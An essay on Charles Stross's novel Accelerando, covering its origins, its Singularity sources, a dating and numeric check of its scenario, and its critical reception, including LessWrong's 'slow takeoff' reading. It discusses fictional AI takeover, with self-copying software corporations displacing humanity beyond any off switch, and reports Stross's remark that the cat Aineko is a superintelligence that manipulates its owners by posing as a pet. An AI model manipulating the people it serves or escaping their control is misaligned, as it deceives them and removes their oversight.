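# Charles Stross's Accelerando as a scenario of the 21st century

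## How the novel came to be written, 1998 to 2005

*Accelerando* (2005) is a science fiction novel by Charles Stross, a British writer who lives in Edinburgh. The title is the musical direction for "getting faster". Its nine linked stories follow one family through the twenty-first century, as software surpasses human beings and then dismantles most of the solar system for raw material. The main human characters are Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away; his daughter, Amber; and her son, Sirhan. Manfred's robot cat, Aineko, grows more intelligent with every upgrade.

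Early in the century, Manfred gets a phone call in Amsterdam from what appears to be a Russian artificial intelligence that wants to defect. The callers are actually software copies of lobsters' nervous systems, and he finds them work running an automated factory in space for an investor called Bob Franklin. He marries and then bitterly divorces Pamela, who chases tax exiles for the US government. Their daughter Amber escapes her mother as a teenager by selling herself into slavery to a shell company, and goes to work near Jupiter. A software copy of her then travels with some sixty others to an alien communications router three light years away, in a starship the size of a drinks can. Beyond the router they find an enormous computer whose builders have vanished, leaving it to scavengers and self-running corporations. By the time the travellers get home, superhuman intelligences have converted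 the inner solar system into computers and run an economy that no unaltered human mind can join. The remaining people live in floating cities on Saturn, and among them is Sirhan, the son of the Amber who stayed behind. The family campaigns for an evacuation and loses the election, but escapes with the lobsters' help. In the last story Aineko, which has been manipulating its owners for decades, comes back to make Manfred an offer.

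All nine stories first ran in *Asimov's Science Fiction*, an American magazine.

| Part of the novel | Stories, with the issue of *Asimov's* | Main character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Takeoff | "Lobsters" (June 2001), "Troubadour" (Oct/Nov 2001), "Tourist" (Feb 2002) | Manfred |
| Point of Inflexion | "Halo" (June 2002), "Router" (Sept 2002), "Nightfall" (April 2003) | Amber |
| Singularity | "Curator" (Dec 2003), "Elector" (Oct/Nov 2004), "Survivor" (Dec 2004) | Sirhan, with the rest of the family |

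These dates come from the publication history that Stross printed in the book, which is more reliable than memory. In a May 2026 comment on the forum Hacker News, Stross, posting as cstross, said that "Lobsters" was published in a magazine in 2002, but it was published in 2001.

Ace Books published the novel in the United States on July 5, 2005, and Orbit followed in Britain a month later. Stross also released a free electronic edition under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and share the text if they credit him, don't sell it and don't alter it. The novel won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel and reached the shortlists for the Hugo and Arthur C. Clarke awards. "Lobsters" on its own had already been a Hugo and Nebula finalist.

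*Accelerando* took Stross five years to write. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Stross, Charles* calls it a "fix-up", the trade term for a novel built out of magazine stories. Stross was already joking about the label before the book came out, in Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), a public question-and-answer session on the WELL, an early online community. He said that Ace was "institutionally allergic" to fix-ups, so *Accelerando* was officially not one. He also called it a multi-book series "that's been through a car crusher", which fairly describes how it reads.

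### The dot-com years and the Extropians

Stross trained as a pharmacist, hated it, took a one-year conversion degree in computer science, and spent much of the 1990s at start-ups in Scotland. The last was Datacash, which handled card payments for online merchants. He told Lebkowsky's forum that he joined as "programmer number one" two weeks before the company legally existed and left two months after it floated on the stock market.

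The job was miserable for much of that time. In an extract from his memoirs in Boing Boing's *Charlie Stross's autobiography* (2009), he describes two years of stress, with fiction as a weekend distraction. For months his worst problem was a French bank's payment subsidiary, whose system would process a customer's card and then lose the acknowledgement if the line between London and Paris dropped. Twenty years after the novel appeared, he told the news agency AFP that the book was his attempt to "bottle up all the future shock" of those years, when he was an overworked programmer close to a breakdown and the company was growing exponentially. The early chapters show a similar overload in Manfred, who can barely keep up with his incoming messages.

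Stross was also a journalist, which matters nearly as much to the novel. From 1998 he wrote the Linux column for the British magazine *Computer Shopper*. After the internet bubble burst in 2000, a new job fell through before he could start it, and he lived mostly off writing about Linux and free software, meaning programs that anyone may copy and modify. Manfred seems to embody the free software movement's ethic. He signs his patents over to a "Free Intellect Foundation" and lives on what the people he has made rich give him in gratitude.

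In a 2026 comment, Stross dated the writing of "Lobsters" to 1998. In the 2003 session, he listed it among the things he did "in 1998 and early 1999", and a reader who blogs as lethargic_man dates it to 1999. A date around New Year 1999 would roughly fit all three accounts.

A more specific source of the ideas than the office was the Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists, many of them libertarians, who wanted to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human brain. People on their mailing list argued about self-improving AI, freezing the dead and space colonies years before those subjects had a wider audience. Stross read the list and met his fellow novelist Ken MacLeod through it, but he was never a convert. In 2003 he called himself a "fellow-traveller" who had no quarrel with the group's goals but didn't accept all of its ideas and found some of its proposed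 methods dubious. His later opinions of the whole milieu are much harsher. The group's influence shows in the first chapter, where Bob Franklin specialises in "extropian investment fields" and has known Manfred for nearly a decade through a closed mailing list.

### Borrowed ideas

The idea of the Singularity comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Stross's engagement with this idea shaped his career more than any other influence. The primary text is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It argues that if technology produces something more intelligent than people, that intelligence will drive further progress, including the design of still more intelligent successors, with each round taking less time than the one before. The Singularity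 is the point past which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The statistician I. J. Good had already described the runaway step in 1965, when he wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make. Vinge added a date, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He also described ways it could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people supposed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and there would be very powerful machines but no runaway.

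Vinge also observed in the paper that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had run into "an opaque wall across the future", because they could not describe minds greater than their own. Stross gets around this problem by staying with the people the change leaves behind. Vinge thought that better connections between people and computers ("intelligence amplification") could be an easier route to greater-than-human intelligence than machines alone, and he recommended work on interfaces that let a person use the network without sitting in one spot. Manfred, who wears display glasses and has sixty-four small supercomputers sewn into his jacket, more or less uses the kind of interface Vinge recommended. Vinge expected the final change to be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", whereas Stross spreads it over decades.

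Uploading means copying a nervous system into software that then runs as the original did. The version Stross used belongs to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who set it out in his book *Mind Children* (1988). The premise appears in Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book: what an animal has learned resides in alterable connections between its cells. If so, a copy of the cells' behaviour and connections ought to carry the learning with it. Moravec, in *Dualism through Reductionism*, puts the reader in an operating room with a robot brain surgeon and a dormant computer, and insists that he means it as a real and highly desirable possibility. For him it answers the "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake us. The web page *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes the operation step by step:

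1. The patient sits awake while the surgeon's billions of microscopic fingers expose the outermost layer of the brain and record what each cell is doing.
2. A computer builds a simulation that reproduces the activity of those cells.
3. The surgeon removes the cells and wires the remaining tissue to the simulation in their place.
4. The process repeats, layer by layer, until the skull is empty and the whole mind is running on the computer.

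Because the procedure is gradual, the patient is conscious throughout, and there is no obvious moment at which one person stops and another begins. Stross took this procedure and started with a simpler animal. In the background news of his first chapter, researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters "one neuron at a time", beginning with the stomatogastric ganglion, a real cluster of about thirty nerve cells that controls the lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists had been studying it for decades.

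Computronium is matter rearranged to do as much computing as physics allows. Darling, in *Matrioshka brain*, defines it as material engineered at the atomic scale to process information. The novel's characters call everything else "dumb matter", a contrast central to the review in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011). Moravec's estimates in *Pigs in Cyberspace* show why anyone would want computronium. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10^56, and the storage for one human mind, with a simulated body and surroundings, at about 10^18 bits. If each bit takes ten atoms, the solar system could hold about 10^37 people, so a planet with a few billion people on its surface leaves nearly all of its matter unused.

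Between 1997 and 1999, Robert Bradbury, a computer scientist and a regular on the Extropians list, worked on how to power such a thing. List members had been imagining "Jupiter brains", solid computers the size of a planet. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury declared these obsolete, since a solid object that large would use most of its energy to pump coolant. He proposed nested shells of computers around a star. The innermost shell absorbs starlight, computes with it, and radiates waste heat. The next shell runs on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on outward. He estimated that one shell might use about 30% of the star's power and a full nest 80 to 90%. The result would have more than 10^15 times the thinking capacity of the human population. He named it the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls, remarking that an idea needs a cool name to become popular.

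In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), Bradbury described his paper on the subject as more a collection of notes than a formal presentation. He was replying to a list member who had pointed out that light takes longer to cross a larger brain, so it must think more slowly as it grows. Bradbury agreed that size has diminishing returns. Stross kept this limitation and based a good deal of the plot on it. His superintelligences stay at home because bandwidth is scarce anywhere else.

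The novel marks time by the computing power of the solar system, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per kilogram and counted in powers of ten. Stross told Lebkowsky's forum that he also "stole" this measure, from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He gave the wrong title for the book, which is *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The Stone City's *Accelerando* (2005), a review from the month after publication, finds the influence of Kurzweil's book throughout the first few chapters. Some of the resemblance may come from a shared source, since Stross told AFP he believes Kurzweil "strip-mined" the Extropians' conversations for his own books. Stross (2003) explained late in the WELL session that he made the cat "Aineko" out of Aibo, Sony's robot dog.

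### A scenario, not a forecast

*Accelerando* is a scenario, which is one path through the future with enough detail for readers to see how each step might lead to the next. Stross put no odds on any of it. A forecast is a claim with a date and odds, such as a 70% chance of an event by 2030. Others can score that claim afterwards, and over many such claims they can check whether the events a person gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

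The detail that makes a scenario vivid also makes it improbable. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, all ten will happen only about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and the novel has far more than ten. So Stross deserves little criticism if the century departs from his plot. For the same reason, some good guesses about mobile computing in the early chapters are very little evidence that the inner planets will be converted as the later chapters describe.

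Stross said much the same while he was still writing. He told the forum in 2003 that he couldn't predict the future, but he could "try to invent a plausible one". He thought he could extrapolate wearable computers, software agents, gestural interfaces and business models descended from open source, but he assumed he would miss something enormous, as the science fiction of the 1970s had missed the personal computer. He rated *Accelerando* "a bit more rigorous" than his space opera *Singularity Sky* because it starts much closer to the present. He also expected it to be obsolete by the time he finished.

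Accelerando also has to work as a family saga, so recognisable people must last the century, and events must go slowly enough for them to react. It is hard to know how much of the slow takeoff comes from the needs of the story and how much from Stross's judgement about technology. He also likes jokes. In the bulletin that reports the lobster experiment, Europe has achieved peaceful political union and is using it to harmonise the curvature of bananas. The lobster experiment extrapolates from laboratory work, but the bananas are a joke about Brussels and shouldn't be counted as a failed prediction.

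The novel still contains plenty to check. In the same few pages, NASA cannot put a man on the Moon, online translation is so cheap that a thick Russian accent sounds like parody, and Manfred absorbs more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of audio and video every day. Later chapters give figures for the solar system's computing power.

Parts of the opening chapter can't date from 1998. The air in Manfred's bar is full of "WiMAX", a trade name that dates from 2001. Manfred also talks about building Matrioshka brains, a name Bradbury announced on the list in July 1999, so that passage is probably later than the first draft. lethargic_man notes that the setting moved too, from 2012 in the magazine story to 2015 in the novel. The safe date for the book's wording is therefore 2005, and crediting Stross with an earlier prediction requires finding it in the *Asimov's* version.

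## The scenario decade by decade

Stross rarely states the year. Most chapters contain short news bulletins that announce a new decade and report how much of the solar system's matter is now used for computing, and the characters' small talk gives further clues. Together these date the early events to within a year or two and the later ones to within a decade.

In "Lobsters", Manfred says the KGB hasn't existed for more than twenty years. The Soviet security service lost that name in 1991, so the story can't take place before 2012. "Troubadour" opens "Three years later". The bulletin in "Tourist" places that story on the eve of the third decade, and a character says Bob Franklin first met Manfred in Amsterdam eight years ago, which again points to 2012. If the novel opened in 2015, as lethargic_man suggests, "Tourist" would take place in 2023, after the third decade had begun.

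| Chapter | Approximate date | Clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. "Lobsters" | 2012 | The KGB has been gone for over twenty years |
| 2. "Troubadour" | 2015 | Three years later, in November |
| 3. "Tourist" | 2020 | Eve of the third decade, eight years after Amsterdam |
| 4. "Halo" | About 2030 | Fourth decade; Amber, born in chapter 2, is in her early teens |
| 5. "Router" | Early 2040s | Fifth decade; the starship is nearing the end of a seven-year voyage |
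| 6. "Nightfall" | Early 2050s | Sixth decade, eight years after the ship's arrival |
| 7. "Curator" | 2070s | Eighth decade |
| 8. "Elector" | 2080s | Ninth decade, a billion seconds (32 years) or more after the Singularity |
| 9. "Survivor" | Centuries later | The refugees have settled around other stars |

The gaps between chapters are three years, then five, then roughly ten for each of the next three, then twenty, ten, and finally centuries. The near-future part therefore covers only eight years and is over by 2020. The blog post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, which reprints most of the later bulletins, incorrectly has a decade passing between each chapter, starting in about 2020. Kirkus Reviews correctly placed the opening in the century's second decade in its 2005 review.

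A few dates clash. Radio telescopes pick up the first alien signal two years before "Tourist", so in about 2018, but in the fifth-decade bulletin of "Router" that signal is only fifteen years old. Mercury has vanished in "Router" but is still "well on the way to disintegration" in "Curator", some thirty years later. Stross doesn't seem to have kept a master chronology.

### Brains against chips

The changes in the story begin with cheap computing. The bulletin in "Lobsters" compares one day's births with one day's output of circuit boards. Factories make 250,000 boards, each rated at ten petaflops, or 10^16 operations per second. Each board has about a tenth of the lower bound for a human brain's computing capacity, which puts that bound at about 10^17 operations per second.

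- Boards: 250,000 × 10^16 = 2.5 × 10^21 operations per second
- Babies: 50,000 × 10^17 = 5 × 10^21 operations per second

The machines are one doubling behind, and the narrator expects them to take the lead in fourteen months. That is consistent with "Tourist", where the number of processors doubles every fourteen months, but the story's figure of 50,000 births a day is far too low. The real figure is well over 300,000, so the machines would be about four doublings behind and would need more than four years to take the lead. Fifty thousand births a day also couldn't produce the nine billion people of chapter 4.

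"Troubadour" repeats the comparison three years on, but its figures are badly wrong. The 45,000 babies born each day now represent 10^23 MIPS, and so do the thirty million processors made each day. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so each baby's brain comes to about 2 × 10^24 instructions per second, about twenty million times the figure in "Lobsters". The most likely explanation is that Stross meant 10^23 instructions per second and wrote MIPS, but this is an inference. Without the extra factor of a million, a brain comes to 2 × 10^18, well above the earlier lower bound, and a processor has about a third of the power of one of the boards in "Lobsters".

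The crossover has also barely moved. It was fourteen months off in 2012, and in 2015 it is still ten months off.

The same bulletin introduces the threshold for the Singularity, an average of 1 MIPS per gram of planetary mass. Stross gives the planets a combined mass of 2 × 10^27 kilograms, or 2 × 10^30 grams, so the threshold is 2 × 10^36 instructions per second. The Singularity is due about ten years after the crossover, yet the narrator adds that the time remaining is "down to single-digit years".

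Correcting the units creates a new problem, because the later chapters depend on the inflated numbers. Suppose that output has always doubled every fourteen months. All the chips made so far then add up to about twenty months of current production, and it is easy to work out how long the threshold takes from there:

| | As printed | With the units corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One brain, instructions per second | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^18 |
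| One processor, instructions per second | 3 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Doublings needed to reach the threshold | 15 | 35 |
| Date at fourteen months per doubling | About 2033 | About 2056 |

In "Halo" the solar system has already passed the threshold. This fits the printed figures, especially since the doubling time has by then shrunk to twenty million seconds, or under eight months. The bulletin in "Halo" also puts the human population's total at 10^28 MIPS, which keeps each brain at the inflated value, so if "Troubadour" contains a slip, Stross carried it into the later story.

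The threshold is fairly arbitrary, because the average mainly measures how much matter has yet to be converted. Jupiter makes up most of the planetary mass, and its hydrogen is still untouched in the 2030s, so even an enormously intelligent civilisation could score close to zero.

### Agents, companies and lobsters

Manfred does much of his thinking outside his brain, in a "metacortex" of software agents that runs on whatever processors it can borrow, including those in his robot cat. When he has a new idea, agents research it and report back while he sleeps. Even in "Lobsters" he has a thousand petaflops of computing power behind his glasses, equal to ten human brains by that chapter's estimate.

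In "Tourist," a teenage mugger in Edinburgh steals Manfred's glasses, and Manfred can't remember who he is or why he came. The thief puts them on, starts calling himself Macx, and tries to sell lobsters to a church. People in this scenario have moved a large part of their minds onto computers years before anybody can upload a whole human brain. Amber grows up with implants, and half of her thinking happens on external processors.

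Companies change in a similar way, with larger consequences. In the first chapter, the fragments of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries and swap ownership so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company that owed the money no longer exists. By 2015 Manfred has more than sixteen thousand companies of his own. Each has three other companies in the group as its directors and is itself a director of three more. The companies have no employees, and each runs a script that determines what it does and what instructions it passes down. Together they form a kind of computer, built out of company law, that works out how to allocate resources as a state planning office would.

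Pamela's lawyer attacks this network with lawsuits that are also generated automatically, one every sixteen seconds. Manfred reckons that a week of this would clog every court in the United States. Neither side can read what its machines are filing, and the courts still work at human speed.

Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician and former professor of Marxist economics, sees the danger in Manfred's invention straight away. He is happy for companies to need no human beings, but he objects to letting them direct people, because that would enslave people to "an abstract machine". Manfred replies that the market is already an abstract machine, and a lousy one, and both men turn out to be right.

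The lobsters set a legal precedent. Franklin objects that they are just software, and Manfred answers that people will say the same about Franklin once he is an upload. Manfred insists on a contract of employment for them. Eight years later he and Gianni are campaigning for an Equal Rights Amendment that would let any sapient being vote and own property. Manfred wants a definition of a person that works for uploads, group minds, possible aliens and "sentient corporations". His reasons are humane, but the definition would also strengthen the companies' legal position.

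By the sixth-decade bulletin the companies are conscious, and an "attack of self-aware corporations" is the immediate cause of humanity's loss of dominance. Good and Vinge had described something closer to a single machine waking up in a laboratory. A company is in some ways a better candidate for taking over, because it can already own property, sign contracts, sue and outlive its founders, and is legally expected to pursue its own interests. A company run by software can also copy itself, and the copies that gather resources fastest become the most common, so a takeover can happen without anyone designing or even wanting it. There is also no single machine to switch off, since the successful companies are competing with one another as well as with people. Decades later, the refugees' laws on Saturn prohibit forming a limited liability company, in the same short list that prohibits slavery.

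### Taking the planets apart

The industry that dismantles the planets starts with Franklin's plan for a factory on a comet. His engineers can't yet build a factory that copies itself completely, so they plan to run it from Earth, ship up the parts that are too difficult to make on site, and hand over more of the work to the factory as they learn. But the signal delay makes remote control hopeless beyond a couple of light-minutes. Human crews cost too much for a fifty-year project, and Franklin doesn't expect anyone to write a good enough AI that decade. The job goes to uploaded lobsters, who need no life support and want to get away from people.

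By 2020 the lobsters are running a mining colony while every human space programme stagnates. Around 2030 Amber starts a similar expansion on Jupiter's moons, which makes her the ruler of a small state. Cables trailing from the moon Amalthea through Jupiter's magnetic field generate the electricity for the lasers that push her starship.

Then the builders run short of material. Chapter 4's total of 10^33 MIPS equals 500 MIPS per gram of planet, and in chapter 5, about a decade later, that figure has only doubled, to around 1,000. Almost all the remaining matter is deep inside planets, so further growth requires taking the planets apart.

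Mercury is the first planet to be dismantled, followed by Venus, Mars, the Moon and the asteroids, and their material goes into shells of tiny computers around the Sun. Starting with Mercury makes physical sense because it is small and close to the Sun. Lifting all of its mass out of its own gravity would take a little over an hour of the Sun's entire output. Jupiter would take about 170 years, which agrees with the narrator's remark in "Curator" that dismantling it would take centuries even with all of the Sun's energy.

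The computing figures for the shells are less sensible. With a thousandth of the planetary mass converted, the shells run at 10^42 MIPS, or 10^48 instructions per second. If they captured all of the Sun's light, they would have about 4 × 10^-22 joules per instruction. Erasing a single bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, roughly seven times as much, and the minimum is higher for Stross's computers because they glow red hot. The machines could avoid this limit by computing reversibly, without erasing anything. Or the figure may contain the same stray factor of a million, in which case the energy is ample.

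### Economics 2.0 and the flight to Saturn

Money is losing importance in the first chapters. Manfred calls his way of life agalmic, meaning that people give things away and reputation replaces money. Reputations trade on an exchange, and Manfred's falls twenty points in two hours during a general panic. Gianni hopes to make goods so plentiful that nobody needs to charge for them, as nobody charges for air.

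By the 2070s the machines have developed Economics 2.0, a set of algorithms that allocates resources better than markets do, and capitalism collapses because it can't compete. Economics 2.0 is in effect a more developed version of Manfred's planning network, but it serves someone else. Human traders can compare almost any two things by their prices. Economics 2.0 replaces the price with a far more complicated model of what each party desires and experiences, so a trader has to follow the workings of minds much larger than its own to judge an offer. An unaltered human brain can't keep the terms of a deal in mind, let alone negotiate them.

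A person can join Economics 2.0 only through "dehumanizing cognitive surgery", and may afterwards no longer care about what they had wanted to buy. Being shut out of Economics 2.0 is therefore different from ordinary unemployment, where people can retrain or live on savings. The official guide for new arrivals on Saturn lists contracts with Economics 2.0 entities among the things that are legal but stupid, along with murder and buying bridges from strangers.

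Saturn's floating cities provide free food, housing and clothes, so people don't become poor in any familiar sense. A murder victim even gets a new body at the killer's expense. The guide describes the place as richer than any society its readers will have heard of, but a poverty-stricken backwater compared with its neighbours. But those neighbours, minds living in the cloud around the Sun, want the land because they want more matter and human beings use a whole planet inefficiently.

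The refugees call these minds the Vile Offspring, and some do descend from uploaded people, while others descend from corporations or software. They show little sign of hating anyone. The latest generation is less openly hostile than earlier ones, but more alien. One of their projects is to explore every possible human experience from the inside. They reconstruct historical people from surviving records, simulate their lives, and then dump them on Saturn, where charities supply bodies and the newcomers learn from a guide that their memories of dying are fabricated.

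In the 2080s most people who still have bodies live on Earth. The unfinished shells are blocking the sunlight, plants are dying, and a lattice of space elevators around the equator has begun to carry away the planet's material. According to the ninth-decade bulletin, there are six billion people around the Sun, or ten times as many if copies and simulations are included. Those who understand the situation are trying to leave. Saturn is only a stopping place, since the Offspring will eventually want it too.

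### Why nobody has filled the galaxy

The aliens in the novel have already been through all this, which raises the Fermi paradox of why people can't see other civilisations if the galaxy is old enough for many to have arisen. Stross's answer is that leaving home means giving up nearly all of one's bandwidth. A mind spread over trillions of processors needs fast connections between its parts, and the best connections are close to the star, where the energy and the other minds are. Amber's starship can carry so little hardware that its passengers think at ordinary human speed. In "Nightfall", it is stranded three light years out, five years after its launch lasers went dark without warning.

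Delay adds to the problem for fast thinkers, because the quickest minds at home will live through many billions of subjective years while the ship is away. Even a message from the nearest star would take longer to reach them, in subjective time, than the history of life on Earth. So advanced civilisations stay around their own stars, which is why the sky looks empty.

This could well explain why most of them stay, but it has to explain why all of them do, because a single exception could settle the galaxy. The ship covers three light years in about seven years. At that speed, settlers could cross the galaxy's hundred thousand light years in under 250,000 years. If they stopped every ten light years and spent a thousand years building the next ship, the crossing would still take only about ten million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. The settlers wouldn't need to be highly intelligent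 either, since lobsters can run a self-replicating factory in the novel.

The novel suggests two reasons why civilisations might not spread to other stars. The first is that expansion brings their cleverest members almost no benefit, because whatever they gain comes back too late and over a connection with too little bandwidth. This leaves the slow and the weak to travel, and they may not get far if something stronger wants their matter. The second is that civilisations do not last. The builders of the alien Matrioshka brain have gone, and the corporations and scavengers left inside live off passing visitors and have no interest in settling new stars.

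Neither reply rules out the exception, and the novel includes one. The losers of the struggle at home have good reason to leave, and by the last chapter human refugees have spread to other stars and built their own network. Manfred suggests another exception in "Lobsters" when he tells Pamela that about seventy percent of the ordinary matter in the Andromeda galaxy was already computronium when the light now reaching Earth left it. If he is right, a civilization there expanded far beyond its home system.

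## How the book has been read and used since 2005

Most early reviewers agreed that *Accelerando* was crammed with ideas, but they disagreed about whether it worked as a novel. In 2007 a reviewer in *The American Interest*, a US magazine of politics and culture, called it "the quintessential novel of the Singularity genre". Vinge, Greg Egan and others had written about the same event, but the reviewer thought Stross dealt more directly with the difficult question of what constant acceleration does to people. The reviewer conceded that the plot was thin, but thought Stross deliberately used so much half-explained jargon to make readers feel as swamped as Manfred does. The reviewer also described singularity stories as downbeat, and said the refugees on Saturn must either surrender their humanity or keep running.

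The SF Encyclopedia calls the novel the "fullest attempt yet in sf" to show what a Singularity would do to human life. John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, praised its scale on his site Fourmilab and described it much more optimistically, as the story of humanity's "transcendence".

Peter McCluskey, writing on his blog *Bayesian Investor* in December 2005, found the book entertaining but thought it was a string of loosely related anecdotes by someone keen to show how much he knew. He also pointed out some mistakes. Stross has the Chicago School of economists scream when somebody solves the "calculation problem" (how planners could allocate resources sensibly without market prices), but the Austrian School made that problem famous. Stross also has posthumans huddle together partly for warmth, although heat is a problem for anything that computes.

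McCluskey's best complaint is that technology seems to affect the characters' lives less and less in the later chapters, when it should be changing them ever faster. Stross has an excuse, since by then the family has left the part of the solar system where change is fastest, and the book doesn't show the people who changed most. Still, the first three stories give a better sense of accelerating change than the last three.

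Other critics were harsher. A review at The Stone City criticised the Kurzweil book behind the early chapters for its pseudoscience and "cheerful shallowness". Call to Reason's *A Book* suggested that Stross began with a list of cool things, such as rubberised concrete and company rules written in Python, and added the Macx family afterwards. The reviewer at Kara.Reviews, already tired of posthuman fiction by 2013, gave *Accelerando* three stars out of five. Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando II* took the economics more seriously and compared the novel to Jonathan Swift's satires, which is closer to how Stross himself talks about it.

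### Stross against the singularity

When the novel came out, Stross seemed to believe in much of its technology. In an interview from that time, quoted in *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022), he took mature nanotechnology for granted by the late twenty-first century and saw no real obstacle to connecting brains to computers. Some readers assumed that he expected the rest too, and wrote to him as if he were a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". He answered them in June 2011 with a blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summed up as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He argued that the prospects were poor, but didn't claim to have proved anything impossible.

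Stross expected superhuman AI to arrive, if at all, by way of human-equivalent AI, and he doubted that anyone would have much reason to build that. Human intelligence grew out of a body, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive. A company buys a machine to do work, and has no use for one that is lazy or moody, needs sleep or has a will of its own. Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued with him about where to go. A conscious program would also raise awkward questions, such as whether switching it off is murder, and societies might restrict the research as they restrict experiments on human embryos. He preferred the novelist Karl Schroeder's idea of a machine whose sense of self is attached to its owner, and he used it in his novel *Rule 34* (2011). Such a machine would treat its owner's needs as its own, and would be no more likely to attack its owner than people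 are to shoot themselves.

Stross thought uploading might be possible, but he expected it to start a religious war, because a mind that runs on a computer is hard to reconcile with an immortal soul. He also doubted that uploads would benefit much. Human minds evolved to run bodies in a physical world, and he suspected that the body would be harder to simulate than the mind. He quoted Moravec's own warning that a human mind among native programs would be like someone in a diving suit plodding among dolphins.

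His last target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may already be living in a simulation run by an advanced civilisation. Stross set it aside as untestable from the inside. He also suspected that anyone able to simulate their ancestors wouldn't bother with ancestors as primitive as us, though the Vile Offspring in his novel simulate humans. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted his conclusion that there would be no takeoff, hard or slow, and that machines would become steadily more attentive, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

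In the comments, readers criticized Stross's argument about AI. One, signing as Simon, distrusted any argument that relies on nobody wanting to build something, since he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build it tomorrow. Another pointed out that Stross had considered only AI based on a human template. Together these objections make a good answer, because a machine doesn't have to be conscious, or get bored, to design chips and write software better than people do, and runaway self-improvement would need those skills.

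Stross is probably right that buyers prefer obedient machines. But he assumes that engineers can make them, and that a machine that obeys its owner is safe for everyone else. Manfred's companies follow their scripts faithfully, but the descendants of such companies later displace humanity.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen wrote that he would have a hard time taking seriously anyone who put the chance of machine intelligence at 1%, because justifying so low a figure would require an understanding of thought that nobody has. He wasn't replying to Stross, who gave no number, so the argument counts against Stross only if his "unlikely" meant something close to zero.

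The economist Robin Hanson, who had just published his own doubts about self-improving AI, said in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity* that he was honoured Stross had linked to them. The transhumanist IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) carried a reply that also expressed little worry, and mostly enjoyment of the argument. That December Stross told the trade magazine Locus that science fiction had grown lazy about its stock props. He listed AI with time travel and faster-than-light ships as props that may never exist.

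Over the next decade Stross talked less about whether the technology was possible and more about the harm it might do. In notes on the novel posted to his blog in 2013, he said that horrible things happen in the background of what looks like a "Panglossian techno-optimist novel". He wrote that competition pushes capitalism so far that people, like the dodo, become slow and edible prey because they can't keep up.

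In December 2017 Stross told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig, that people had been living with artificial intelligences for centuries, in the form of corporations. A company follows written rules, replaces employees as they wear out, and pursues profit regardless of what individual employees want. The way companies have treated people can therefore suggest how AI will treat them. The comparison works better for motives than for abilities, because a company staffed by people thinks no faster than they do, while the corporations in *Accelerando* win largely because they are fast.

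The programmer Simon Willison, in *5 posts tagged “charlie-stross”*, quotes Stross complaining in November 2023 that rich technologists read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Stross said science fiction writers are entertainers who invent a Torment Nexus (a standing joke about terrible inventions that companies then build) because it makes a good setting, not because they want anyone to spend billions on one. He was talking about other people's novels, but he has made a similar complaint about readers of his own.

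### A "reasonably nice" takeoff

In 2025 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about AI risk, posted *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*. He had noticed that many people who expect a slow takeoff picture only its early years, when life is still recognisable. They imagine many competing powers, with defensive technology stopping any of them from winning outright and something like a normal economy continuing. Arnold thinks this unlikely, but he wanted somebody to write out the scenario, including its politics and economics, all the way to the arrival of superintelligences. He decided that Stross more or less had. It helped that Stross wasn't trying to bring about a political result, although he did need a story that people could follow.

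Arnold considers the novel about as optimistic as a coherent version of such a world could be. He still doesn't believe its ending, because a single expansionist power could overrun the survivors, who couldn't defend even a dim brown dwarf.

Arnold's second worry comes from Hanson. A population can grow and live well while there is still unclaimed matter. Once all of it is owned, people who keep copying themselves divide a fixed stock, and living standards fall to subsistence unless something limits reproduction. Arnold also points out that Stross never makes clear whether the Vile Offspring are conscious, which matters a good deal to anyone inclined to see them as humanity's heirs. A related LessWrong post, *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, guesses that even if superintelligence turns out somewhat nice, most biological humans die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later.

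One commenter compared the novel with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which a malign superintelligence grows out of a program that people unwittingly start running. In *Accelerando*, civilisation reaches superintelligence by adding hardware, and the big jump comes when the inner planets turn into computers. The novel is therefore a better guide for people who think computing power is the bottleneck than for people who fear a sudden discovery in software.

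Stross then replied in the comments that the book was older than Arnold thought "and a lot less optimistic". He said Arnold had missed that the narrator, Aineko, is a superintelligence rather than a cat, and has learned that people are easier to manipulate when it looks like a toy or a pet. The human survivors in the last chapter "aren't even themselves", he wrote, but simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Arnold answered that he hadn't picked up on that, or had perhaps forgotten it.

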